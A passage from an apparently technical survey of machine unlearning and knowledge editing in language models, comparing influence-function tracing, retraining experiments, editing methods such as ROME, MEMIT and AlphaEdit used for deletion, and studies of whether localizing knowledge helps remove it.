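Wikipedia sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, less than the passages TrackStar chose. But this test favours TrackStar, because comparing gradients is a way to estimate the effect of one small training step. The test also measures what the finished model would learn from reading a passage again. Once a model predicts an answer with near certainty, another passage that states it produces almost no gradient for that answer, even if similar passages originally taught the fact. Park and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about what taught the model, but TRAK did not scale. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.001 when Chang and colleagues applied it to all 19.6 million sentences.

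Many of the influential passages that did not state the fact were still related to it. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. When the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the city from the first name. Other results looked like noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a podcast about comics.

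Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar's top results stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text. The documents that taught a fact and those that state it may therefore overlap more in today's largest models, but they still differed at eight billion parameters.

### Training without the supporting sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, like those in their grammar experiments, to run the retraining test that required too much compute for Chang and colleagues. They trained the models on Wikipedia or on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about facts such as capitals and birthplaces. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. They analyzed "supported" facts, whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training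 sentences.

For every supported fact that a model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that named both entities. If an entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they removed its other mentions too. They kept the remaining mentions of more common entities, such as France, because deleting them would have changed the corpus too much. They then trained a second model on what was left.

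Accuracy on supported facts fell by 3.7 percentage points for the larger Common Corpus model (18.8% to 15.1%) and 3.2 points for the Wikipedia model (20.5% to 17.3%). These figures understate the effect, because the unfiltered models never learned most supported facts and the filtered models learned some that the unfiltered ones did not.

| Training data | Supported facts | Learned from full data | Lost after filtering | Gained after filtering | Share of learned facts lost |
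|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, 1.3 billion tokens | 309 | 73 | 40 | 12 | 55% |
| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 601 | 113 | 52 | 30 | 46% |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 659 | 261 | 158 | 40% |

Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the multiple-choice format. A model that has seen no sentences about Warsaw, for example, is less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to choose Prague. Chance may also account for some of the gains and losses. Each training set had only one pair of models, the two models in a pair saw their data in different orders, and there was no control model trained with an equal number of random sentences removed.

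Even so, the Wikipedia model still recalled 398 of its 659 facts (60%) after 2.3 million sentences, about 3,600 per fact, were removed from its training data. The filter probably missed some relevant text, such as sentences with unusual versions of a name. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models recalled facts whose entities never appeared together in the training data. That work attributed the recall to guessing common answers and to transfer from related facts.

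The filtered model is essentially the model you would get by retraining without a forget set of 2.3 million sentences, apart from the order of the data. An unlearning method that matched it perfectly would therefore achieve strict unlearning but leave most of these facts in the model.

### The most influential sentences for a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues then looked at the facts that only the full models had learned, apparently because of the removed sentences. If influence functions traced facts, those sentences should have ranked near the top. But the share of top-ten sentences that named both entities peaked at the 35% mentioned earlier, for the Common Corpus model, and reached only 26% for the Wikipedia model. Naming both entities is also a looser standard than stating the fact, since a sentence can mention Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital.

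For the Wikipedia model with K-FAC, 19% of the top ten sentences named both entities and 66% named only one. This is probably due in part to the scoring, which scales all gradients to the same length, so one mention of a city counts for much more in a very short text. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Other influential sentences expressed the right relation for a different entity, or contained a phrase such as "capital of" without either name.

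The search covered every sentence removed for a given fact but only 5 million of the roughly 193 million others. Searching the whole corpus would add only sentences that do not name both entities, so it could lower these percentages but not raise them.

These results do not settle whether the sentences that named one entity helped to teach the fact. Those sentences could have only made the answer more familiar to the model, or the estimate of their influence could be wrong. To find out, researchers would have to remove the sentences and retrain the model, which Sindlinger and colleagues did not do.

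### Indirect evidence for grammar

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on grammar rather than facts. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena with small transformers of 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, for example "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over "Most adults who left Victoria noticed herself".

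The experiment had four steps:

1. An influence function ranked all the training sentences by how much they supported the model's preference for the grammatical sentences.
2. Hand-written filters set aside direct evidence, meaning sentences that contained the phenomenon itself.
3. The 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, counted as indirect evidence.
4. Dai and colleagues removed these sentences, trained a new model from the same starting parameters and tested it on new sentence pairs. For comparison, they also trained models without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

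Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences for every phenomenon and in all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. This loss was mostly specific to the phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another's lowered it by 0.3. Removing sentences selected by BM25, which ranks them by shared words, lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences, so shared words do not explain the result.

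Direct evidence made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and at most 34.1%. Many of the others had part of the relevant structure. One such sentence, for the example above, was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but no clause between it and the subject. But the filters were imperfect, and Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how much direct evidence the filters had missed.

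So text that lacks the target property can have a large influence, which makes it less likely that the sentences naming only one entity in the fact experiments were all noise. But grammar is easier to learn indirectly than most facts. A rule about pronouns applies to millions of sentences, whereas nothing about other novelists determines where Petra Vanholt was born. Indirect evidence, perhaps her name or her publisher's address, can help a model guess her birthplace but can't establish it. Dai and colleagues note that linguistic theory helps explain why a sentence might support a rule, but there is no comparable theory for facts, so it is hard to tell meaningful results from errors.

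### Choosing a forget set

The right forget set for Vanholt depends on the request. If the owner of the twelve documents wants them removed, the forget set is those twelve, regardless of which documents influenced the answer most.

Suppose instead that Vanholt herself wants the model to stop giving her birthplace. A keyword search should find the twelve documents that state it, and perhaps an interview in which she describes her school in Trieste. An influence estimate might add articles about other novelists from Trieste or other people called Vanholt. Leaving these articles out of the unlearning set could let the model keep guessing correctly. Including them would mean trying to remove legitimate information about other people, and the evidence from Sindlinger and colleagues suggests that the model might still give the birthplace even then.

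Listing every fact in the twelve documents and suppressing each one is also a poor substitute for removing the documents. A model retrained without them would still learn the facts that appear in other sources. It would also lose things that a list of facts leaves out, such as the documents' exact wording.

### Tracing knowledge instead of data

Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, propose letting people request the removal of knowledge or an ability directly, without translating the request into training examples. Regulators, business customers and product teams usually can't see a model's training data, so they can't name the examples to forget, but they can describe what the model should no longer know. Under this proposal, requests need not include a retain set, and there is no retrained model to compare the result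 with. Tan and Gong still consider the removal of particular data essential for privacy, for example when a user withdraws consent.

They also argue that this would be closer to human forgetting, which often drops details and keeps general ideas, and that it might free capacity for new learning. This part of their case is weaker. They acknowledge the objection that AI need not copy the brain, just as aeroplanes do not fly like birds, and their experiments do not test whether unlearning frees capacity.

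Tan and Gong identify three difficulties:

- **Defining the knowledge.** It can be a visual concept, a fact or a way of reasoning, and no single format covers them all. A vague request is hard to turn into a procedure.
- **Setting its boundary.** A request to forget a public figure does not specify whether the model should also forget that person's actions, works or effect on events.
- **Measuring success.** A model may refuse to name something but still reveal through indirect questions that it knows about it.

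The boundary problem closely resembles that of defining an edit's scope, where it was unclear which other facts should change along with a person's birthplace. Strict unlearning avoids the boundary problem because the retrained model determines what should remain, but without that model someone has to decide what to keep.

Tan and Gong's own experiment used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so it is not direct evidence about language models. They tried to make CLIP forget certain dog breeds but still recognise other breeds and broader groups such as retrievers. They had no access to CLIP's training data, so they used photographs from ImageNet. They trained the model until another breed's name fitted each photograph better than the correct one, with extra loss terms to protect its other predictions. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 2.0% on the forgotten breeds and from 65.6% to 54.6%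 on the other breeds.

On a different collection of pet photographs, accuracy on the forgotten breeds fell by only 27% relative to the original model, compared with 98% on ImageNet. For NPO the figures were 35% and 91%. Two methods based on gradient ascent transferred better, with relative falls of 85% and 88%, but on ImageNet they had cut accuracy on the other breeds to 36% and 9%. The request named a breed, but the methods had to learn what to forget from a particular set of images, and those that best preserved other knowledge mostly failed to forget the breed outside that set.

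## Can an editing method delete knowledge?

An editor needs a new answer, and a request for deletion does not supply one. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li and colleagues propose using a refusal. Instead of making the model say that Petra Vanholt was born in Graz, the developer edits it to say that it doesn't know where she was born. With $I$ for the inputs that the edit should affect, the goal becomes

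$$
f_{\text{new}}(q)=r_q \ \text{ for every } q\in I,\qquad f_{\text{new}}(q)=f_{\text{old}}(q)\ \text{ for every other } q,
$$

where $r_q$ is some version of "I don't know". Any existing editor can then work on a forget set.

Li and colleagues justify the refusal by arguing that an unlearned model should respond as a model does to unfamiliar material, and that chat models usually respond to such material by admitting ignorance. The retrained models in TOFU instead write fluent answers with wrong details. Li and colleagues therefore use editing to suppress knowledge, but they do not try to reproduce the retrained model's behavior.

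### Editors compared with unlearning methods

Li and colleagues tested five editing methods and four unlearning methods on two kinds of knowledge. For pretrained knowledge, they used TOFU's 217 questions about real authors and world facts, and tried to make the models forget 40 of the answers. For fine-tuned knowledge, they used PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. They first trained the models to answer all 400 perfectly, then tried to make them forget 20 of the answers.

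The table shows the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's reply, first for forgotten questions and then for retained ones. Before unlearning, this share was 0.82 for Llama-2 and 0.86 for Mistral on world facts, and 1.00 on contracts. The paper calls the refusal training in the second row DPO.

| Method | World facts, Llama-2-7B | World facts, Mistral-7B | Contracts, Llama-2-7B | Contracts, Mistral-7B |
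|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| Refusal training | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

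ROME destroyed almost all the knowledge tested, while GRACE left most or all of it in place. AlphaEdit did best on Llama-2's world facts, even though gradient difference and refusal training had the advantage of a retain set. It also held up best when GPT-4 rephrased the questions. Its overlap on forgotten facts rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with a rise from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE.

To rank the methods, Li and colleagues subtract the first number from the second and add 1. A perfect method scores 2, while a model that has forgotten everything or nothing scores about 1. On Llama-2's world facts, AlphaEdit scores 1.61, WISE 1.48 and gradient difference 1.32. They conclude from results like these that editors are strong baselines for unlearning, especially for pretrained knowledge.

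This advantage does not hold in every test. On Mistral's world facts, gradient difference scores 1.52 by the same formula, ahead of AlphaEdit at 1.40 and WISE at 1.08. On Llama-2, AlphaEdit's lead over gradient difference nearly disappeared when the forget set grew from 40 facts to 80, where AlphaEdit scored 1.64 and gradient difference 1.60.

Editors did worse on the contracts. When the contract forget set grew from 20 answers to 40, AlphaEdit's overlap on Llama-2's retained contracts fell from 0.25 to 0.01, although the model still scored 0.73 on world facts. Li and colleagues suspect that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. Another possible explanation is that AlphaEdit's Wikipedia sample does not protect the retained contracts, and questions about one invented contract probably produce keys much like those for another. Li and colleagues also cut that sample to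 1,000, a hundredth of its original size, to save compute. Neither explanation is complete, because Mistral lost the world facts too in the same test.

### Self-written refusals and merged questions

A model whose output overlaps little with the old answer may still fail to refuse politely. After AlphaEdit, Llama-2 sometimes answered with strange tokens, such as times of day, and after gradient difference it gave unrelated details about an author. Li and colleagues therefore had the model write its own refusals before the edit. They showed it three examples, such as "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter", asked for a similar reply to each question in the forget set, and used these replies as the editing targets.

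In a test with 20 facts to be forgotten, this halved AlphaEdit's overlap on rephrased questions, from 0.21 to 0.10, and lowered its score on retained facts from 0.74 to 0.70. WISE's overlap fell from 0.56 to 0.48 on rephrased questions but rose from 0.26 to 0.46 on the original ones, so it forgot less when asked those. Twenty human raters found that both editors' new refusals fitted the questions better. They rated AlphaEdit's answers as more trustworthy than before and WISE's as slightly less so. The raters scored only answers they considered forgotten, so the ratings exclude failures to forget.

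Query merging addresses the damage that ROME and MEMIT cause when they make many edits. Ordinary edits each need a different answer, but many forgotten questions can share one refusal, so Li and colleagues joined several questions into a single prompt and made one edit for the whole group. The table shows results for 80 forgotten facts on Llama-2, again listing forgotten questions before retained ones.

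| Questions per prompt | Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.02 / 0.42 | 0.07 / 0.71 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.14 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.79 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.61 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.83 |

With five questions per prompt, both editors did about as well as AlphaEdit. With two, the model broke because there were still too many edits. With ten, most of the facts survived, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of retaining a longer context. The useful range is narrow, and a developer would have to find it again for each model and forget set.

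### Three replacement answers and a retrained model

A refusal is only one possible replacement for the old answer. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes methods that suppress the old text, train a refusal, or train a substitute answer. Yoon and colleagues also list refusals and substitute answers separately, because a refusal changes when the model declines to answer, while a substitute changes what it asserts.

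Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared three replacements on TOFU, using Llama-2-7B and a forget set of 20 authors:

- **A meaningless word.** The new answer to every question is "dummy", which earlier work had found more effective with ROME than "I don't know".
- **A wrong answer.** The model learns a false statement with the same form as the true one, for example that a historical novelist writes science fiction.
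- **An avoidant answer.** GPT-4 wrote replies that admit ignorance about the author and then mention something else, such as a book by Jane Austen.

They made an edit for every question about the 20 authors and compared the result with a model retrained without data about those authors. Each cell below gives TOFU's forget quality, then its measure of usefulness. A forget quality above 0.05 counts as a pass. The retrained model's usefulness was 0.61.

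| Editor | "dummy" | Wrong answer | Avoidant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.12 / 0.15 | Output too damaged to score | Output too damaged to score |
| IKE | below 0.00001 / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.47 | below 0.00001 / 0.45 |
| WISE | below 0.00001 / 0.61 | below 0.00001 / 0.60 | below 0.00001 / 0.61 |

ROME and IKE each passed once, and none of the four unlearning baselines passed. Hossain and Kagal therefore conclude that editors can exceed these baselines in the quality of forgetting. However, the comparison used TOFU's original baselines and omitted NPO with a retain loss, which had already passed when forgetting the same share of authors.

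ROME's pass also exposes a weakness in the test. When asked what genre a forgotten author wrote in, the edited model repeated the word "dummy" over and over, which no retrained model would do. It still passed because forget quality does not depend on the text the model writes. The edits also damaged the model's answers about the retained authors. Their overlap with the correct answers was 0.09, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model.

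IKE's pass has a different problem. TOFU calculates the truth ratio using the probabilities of wrong answers on its own list. Hossain and Kagal took their wrong answers from that list, so putting one in the prompt as the new answer directly raises the ratio. IKE's average truth ratio was 0.71 with wrong answers and 0.51 with "dummy", compared with 0.67 for the retrained model. IKE's edits also exist only in the prompt, so anyone who can use the model without it still has access to the old knowledge.

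### Why the two papers disagree about WISE

Li and colleagues rank WISE among the best methods, but in Hossain and Kagal's experiment it failed with every replacement answer, partly because of how it was implemented. Both teams used the same software library, EasyEdit, but WISE changed the model's written replies only in Li and colleagues' experiment. In Hossain and Kagal's set-up, the edits did not apply when the model generated text. The model's replies about the authors it was meant to forget still had an overlap of at least 0.97 with the old answers. WISE's usefulness score was high partly because these written replies had not changed.

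This cannot explain the whole difference, because forget quality is computed from probabilities rather than generated text. Those probabilities varied with the replacement answer, so the edits had some effect on them, but never enough to pass the test.

The data differed too. Li and colleagues got their best results for WISE on 40 world facts that Llama-2 had learned in pretraining, while Hossain and Kagal made 400 edits to fine-tuned knowledge with full-sentence answers. Li and colleagues also found that WISE did poorly at making Llama-2 forget contracts it had learned in fine-tuning, leaving an overlap of 0.68.

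The two papers also define success differently. Li and colleagues reward any reply that avoids the old answer, so a perfect refusal gets full marks. TOFU's test scores models on their similarity to a retrained model. Refusal training fails that test, so even a version of WISE that refused every question correctly would probably fail too. Neither paper separates these causes. Doing so would require testing one working implementation on the same facts by both standards.

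### Knowledge washing

In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) change the editing formula to suit deletion. A simple way to delete facts with MEMIT is to replace each object with the end-of-text marker, so that the model would stop after "The mother tongue of David is". They object that this stores a new association for every deleted one, which uses some of the model's limited capacity and may disturb its other abilities.

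Ideally, they would refit the matrix $W$ to all its stored pairs except the ones to delete, but nobody knows the full list of pairs. Their method, LAW, instead looks for a change $\Delta$ that disturbs the outputs for the unwanted keys as much as possible, within a limit on how much it disturbs the others. With the unwanted keys as the columns of $K_w$ and ordinary keys as the columns of $K$, the problem is

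$$
\max_\Delta\ \|\Delta K_w\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2}\le\beta .
$$

This formula contains no replacement answer, but it measures only how far the outputs move, not in which direction, so $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ score the same. If the layer currently returns $(1,1)$ for a fact's key, moving the output to $(0.5,0.5)$ counts as much as moving it to $(1.5,1.5)$, even though the second move might strengthen the old answer.

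This may be why the starting point matters so much. With a random start, GPT-2 XL still answered 88% of the zsRE facts and 92% of the CounterFact facts that were supposed to be removed. With the same limit $\beta$, but starting from MEMIT edits that replace each answer with the end-of-text marker, it answered 0.1% and 13%. LAW therefore still depends on a replacement answer to find a useful direction.

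Given that start, it deletes more than MEMIT. Of the facts GPT-J could output before deletion, the table shows how many it could still output afterward. The largest dataset comes from Wikipedia. The last row gives the average score on three tests of reasoning and language understanding after the Wikipedia deletions.

| | Facts to delete | After MEMIT | After LAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 1,951 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
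| CounterFact | 5,702 | 20.6% | 3.1% |
| Wikipedia facts | 40,182 | 25.4% | 13.9% |
| Reasoning score (65.6% before) | – | 64.4% | 63.9% |

At the largest scale, unlearning methods based on reversing the training loss left the model unusable, so an editing formula has an advantage for deleting tens of thousands of short facts. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* does not try to control what the model says in place of the deleted facts. A fluent model may name another company when asked who developed ChatGPT, and the paper suggests later training to make it say "I don't know". *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) tries to combine the two steps, so that a model loses the knowledge and reliably refuses questions about it.

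### Removing the old output

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, keep the end-of-text marker as a target but add a requirement about the old answer. Let $K_f$ hold the keys of the facts to delete, $M_f$ the layer's old outputs for them and $M_n$ outputs that lead to the marker. The keys $K_0$ and outputs $M_0$ come from a sample of general knowledge. The new matrix $\tilde W$ should minimise

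$$
\|M_f^\top\tilde WK_f\|^2+\|\tilde WK_f-M_n\|^2+\|\tilde WK_0-M_0\|^2 .
$$

The second and third terms are the same as in an ordinary editor. The first term is zero when the new output vectors are orthogonal to the old ones and so contain no component of them.

For small forget sets, Lin and colleagues make this term exactly zero by multiplying $W$ on the left by a matrix that removes every direction in $M_f$. This matrix acts on the layer's output for every input, including retained facts. Suppose a layer with two output directions returns $(1,1)$ for a deleted fact and $(1,0)$ for a retained one. After the update, every output must be a multiple of $(1,-1)$, so the layer can no longer return $(1,0)$ for the retained fact. Real layers have thousands of output directions, and deleting 50 facts removes at most 50 of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, deleting 50 CounterFact facts with this method reduced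 the average probability of the old answers to zero.

Larger forget sets would use up too many directions, so for these Lin and colleagues instead add a change to $W$, which they find by gradient descent. They restrict the change to directions the general sample does not use, as AlphaEdit does. The table shows results for 1,000 facts on Llama-3.2-3B, with average probabilities for old answers and accuracy for other facts.

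| Method | CounterFact: old answers | CounterFact: rephrased | CounterFact: other facts | zsRE: old answers | zsRE: other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| ROME | 21.9% | 19.6% | 20.5% | 33.7% | 29.6% |
| MEMIT | 13.8% | 14.5% | 17.8% | 29.8% | 29.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% | 10.2% | 15.7% | 27.7% | 28.0% |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0% | 5.1% | 12.4% | 25.3% | 25.3% |

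ZeroUnlearn deleted the CounterFact answers completely, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by about 40% relative to the unedited model. It mostly failed on zsRE, where the old answers kept three quarters of their original probability. ROME had almost no effect in this test, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' experiments, where 80 edits were enough to wreck Llama-2. Such differences suggest that settings and implementation affect these comparisons as much as the choice of method.

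### Facts, subjects and passages

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *KUDA* that editing methods do not transfer directly to unlearning. They say an editor needs a new answer to redirect a question to, which a deletion request does not supply. Editors also work on separate facts, so they are poorly suited to requests that may cover a broad concept. Finally, editors need a subject, a relation and an object, but the material to forget may be whole paragraphs. The paper does not test this argument on editors, since it compares KUDA only with unlearning methods.

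With the methods above, a developer can always supply a target, such as a refusal, a wrong answer or the end-of-text marker, but the methods don't determine which target is right. For strict unlearning, the right target would be the retrained model's output, so the missing-targets problem returns.

KUDA avoids choosing a replacement answer by training on ordinary text and pushing the model's hidden states for that text away from their original direction. It also uses a projection like AlphaEdit's to protect retained text. On MUSE's news articles, the score on retained questions was 53.1, compared with 55.0 before unlearning. But the score on questions about the forgotten articles fell from 63.4 to 0.3, far below the retrained model's 33.3. On the Harry Potter books, the two models' scores were much closer, at 26.7 for KUDA and 28.9 for the retrained model. Training without a replacement answer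 therefore lets KUDA work with passages, but it doesn't determine when unlearning should stop.

Query merging does little to answer the point about broad concepts. It reduces the number of edits, but someone still has to list every question. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, go further by automating the list for a named person or thing. For Jackie Chan, their method works as follows:

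1. It retrieves facts about him from the public database Wikidata, turns them into prompts and adds paraphrases.
2. It keeps the prompts whose keys best cover the range of the whole set.
3. For each prompt, it searches for a change to the hidden state that makes the model answer "Unknown". An added penalty keeps the changed states close to one another.
4. It stores the results with MEMIT's formula.

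The penalty matters because prompts about the same person can produce similar keys. If those keys need very different outputs, a least-squares formula returns a compromise that may be wrong for all of them. Deletion has an advantage over ordinary editing here because the prompts can share one refusal as their target, which removes much of the conflict. Han and colleagues report better forgetting than earlier editing and unlearning methods on RWKU and TOFU, with only tens of prompts per subject. The method still needs a named subject with known facts, so it would work better for a film star than for an obscure novelist or a field such as virology.

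Passages remain the hardest case for editing methods. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* lists its dependence on triples as a limitation, and ZeroUnlearn uses the same format. Even sentence-length targets can make a model produce gibberish, as Hossain and Kagal found when they used ROME with both wrong answers and avoidant ones as targets. To stop a model from reciting a 1,000-token passage, an editing method might need a key for every token the model predicts correctly, and a replacement for each of those tokens.

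## Does knowing where knowledge is stored help to change or remove it?

ROME and MEMIT edit early or middle feed-forward layers, partly because causal tracing found its largest average effects there. Many unlearning methods likewise update only the parameters that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge. Both practices assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no support for it.

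### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase and colleagues compared two measurements at each layer of GPT-J, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly. The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that returns when they restore the feed-forward outputs of that layer and its nearest neighbours. The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability after an edit at that layer, as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

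At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect ROME's high scores at almost every layer. Its average was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But the result also held for rephrased prompts, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. Location might still matter more for erasing a fact than for replacing it, so Hase and colleagues also tried lowering the probability of the right answer. Across five versions of the task and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

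Their suggested explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. As a simplified example, suppose layer 18 adds 3 to the model's score for "Seattle" and layer 6 adds nothing. To cancel the fact, an editor can bring the total to 0 by setting either layer 18's contribution to 0 or layer 6's to −3. The edit to layer 6 leaves everything stored in layer 18 intact, but testing only the model's answer would not distinguish it from the edit to layer 18.

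### Unlearning in the right and the wrong place

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about unlearning. They compared three ways of choosing which value vectors $v_i$ in the feed-forward layers to update. The first ranks the vectors by how strongly the forget set activates them. The second, MemFlex, selects vectors whose gradients on the forget set are large and differ in direction from those on the retain set. The third, WAGLE, weighs a vector's contribution to forgetting against the likely damage to retained knowledge.

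For each method, Lee and colleagues applied NPO to the top 10% of value vectors and then to a random 10%, with a tenth of TOFU as the forget set. A single measurement can favour a method that simply forgets more, so they compared the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, summarised as the area under a curve (higher is better).

| Value vectors updated | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
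| Random 10% | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Strongest activation | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection ranked first on both models. In two follow-up tests, one with a smaller share of vectors and one with RMU, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection, but its forget quality was worse at the same loss of usefulness.

This could mean that location does not matter, or that all three methods chose the wrong vectors. To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge in a known place:

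1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set alone, which produced the retrained model.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They then unlearned the forget set, either by updating those same vectors or by updating a different random 10%.

Updating the right vectors gave no detectable advantage over updating the wrong ones. Across four unlearning losses and two models, the smallest p-value for a difference was 0.31. With NPO on Llama, the area was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones.

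The perfect solution in this set-up is to return the trained vectors to the values they had after the first step. Knowing which vectors to change is not enough to find it, because the unlearning methods have no access to those earlier values and receive only a loss on the model's final output. Lee and colleagues therefore used a more direct target and trained the Llama model to match the retrained model's feed-forward outputs at every layer. Updating the wrong vectors matched those outputs about as well as updating the right ones.

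Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, got a similar result with another kind of planted fact. They trained each synthetic fact into either Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or an added LoRA module. A localisation score identified which of the two held a fact with an accuracy of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But unlearning with NPO worked better in the LoRA module for 35 of the 36 facts, and the place that held the fact was the better place to intervene for only 17 of the 36.

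In a separate comparison on data derived from TOFU, Qian and colleagues found that random selection did better than seven of nine other ways of choosing parameters, with both NPO and SimNPO. Their own method, which ranks parameters by the predicted effect of the unlearning step, beat random selection only narrowly. The best choice also depended on the loss, as the sets their method selected for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their parameters.

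### Layers that look a fact up

The strongest evidence that location matters comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing tends to pick components that turn stored information into an answer, rather than those that retrieve it. Disabling the components that produce the answer could stop the model from answering one form of a question but leave it able to use the information when the question is asked another way.

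To find the retrieval step, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sports of 1,567 athletes from the hidden states at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose quickly between about layers 2 and 8, so they took the feed-forward layers in that range to be where the model retrieves the sport. For CounterFact, where the answers don't fall into a few categories, they first found the components that directly affect the answer, and then the feed-forward layers that supply those components with information.

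They then fine-tuned only the chosen components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport after unlearning that all the basketball players play basketball. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

| Parameters updated | Sentence completion | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
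| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

Most methods appeared to work when the test question had the same form as in unlearning. When the test was multiple choice, models edited at the locations chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching still gave the right answer most of the time. Choosing locations at random barely worked, but Guo and colleagues used the learning rate they had tuned for causal tracing, which may explain part of the failure.

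They also tested whether the knowledge would come back by editing the model to give a few dozen athletes the wrong sport, retraining it on the true sports of half of them, and testing it on the other half. Models edited according to causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%. A possible reason is that edits guided by causal tracing left information about the original sport in the early layers, where probes could still read it almost perfectly. Probes of the same layers read it much less well after edits to the lookup layers.

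The advantage of updating the lookup layers over unrestricted fine-tuning is less clear. In the relearning test, updating the whole model, all feed-forward layers or random components gave results close to updating the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no method let the model relearn more than 7%, so the test could not separate them. Updating the lookup layers was clearly better at making new answers carry over to multiple choice. Guo and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against choosing components by their effect on the output, but weaker evidence that finding the lookup layers makes removal last longer than using no localisation.

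This does not conflict with the results of Hase and colleagues, who also found causal tracing a poor guide and did not test multiple choice or relearning.

### LACUNA: measuring whether unlearning hits its target

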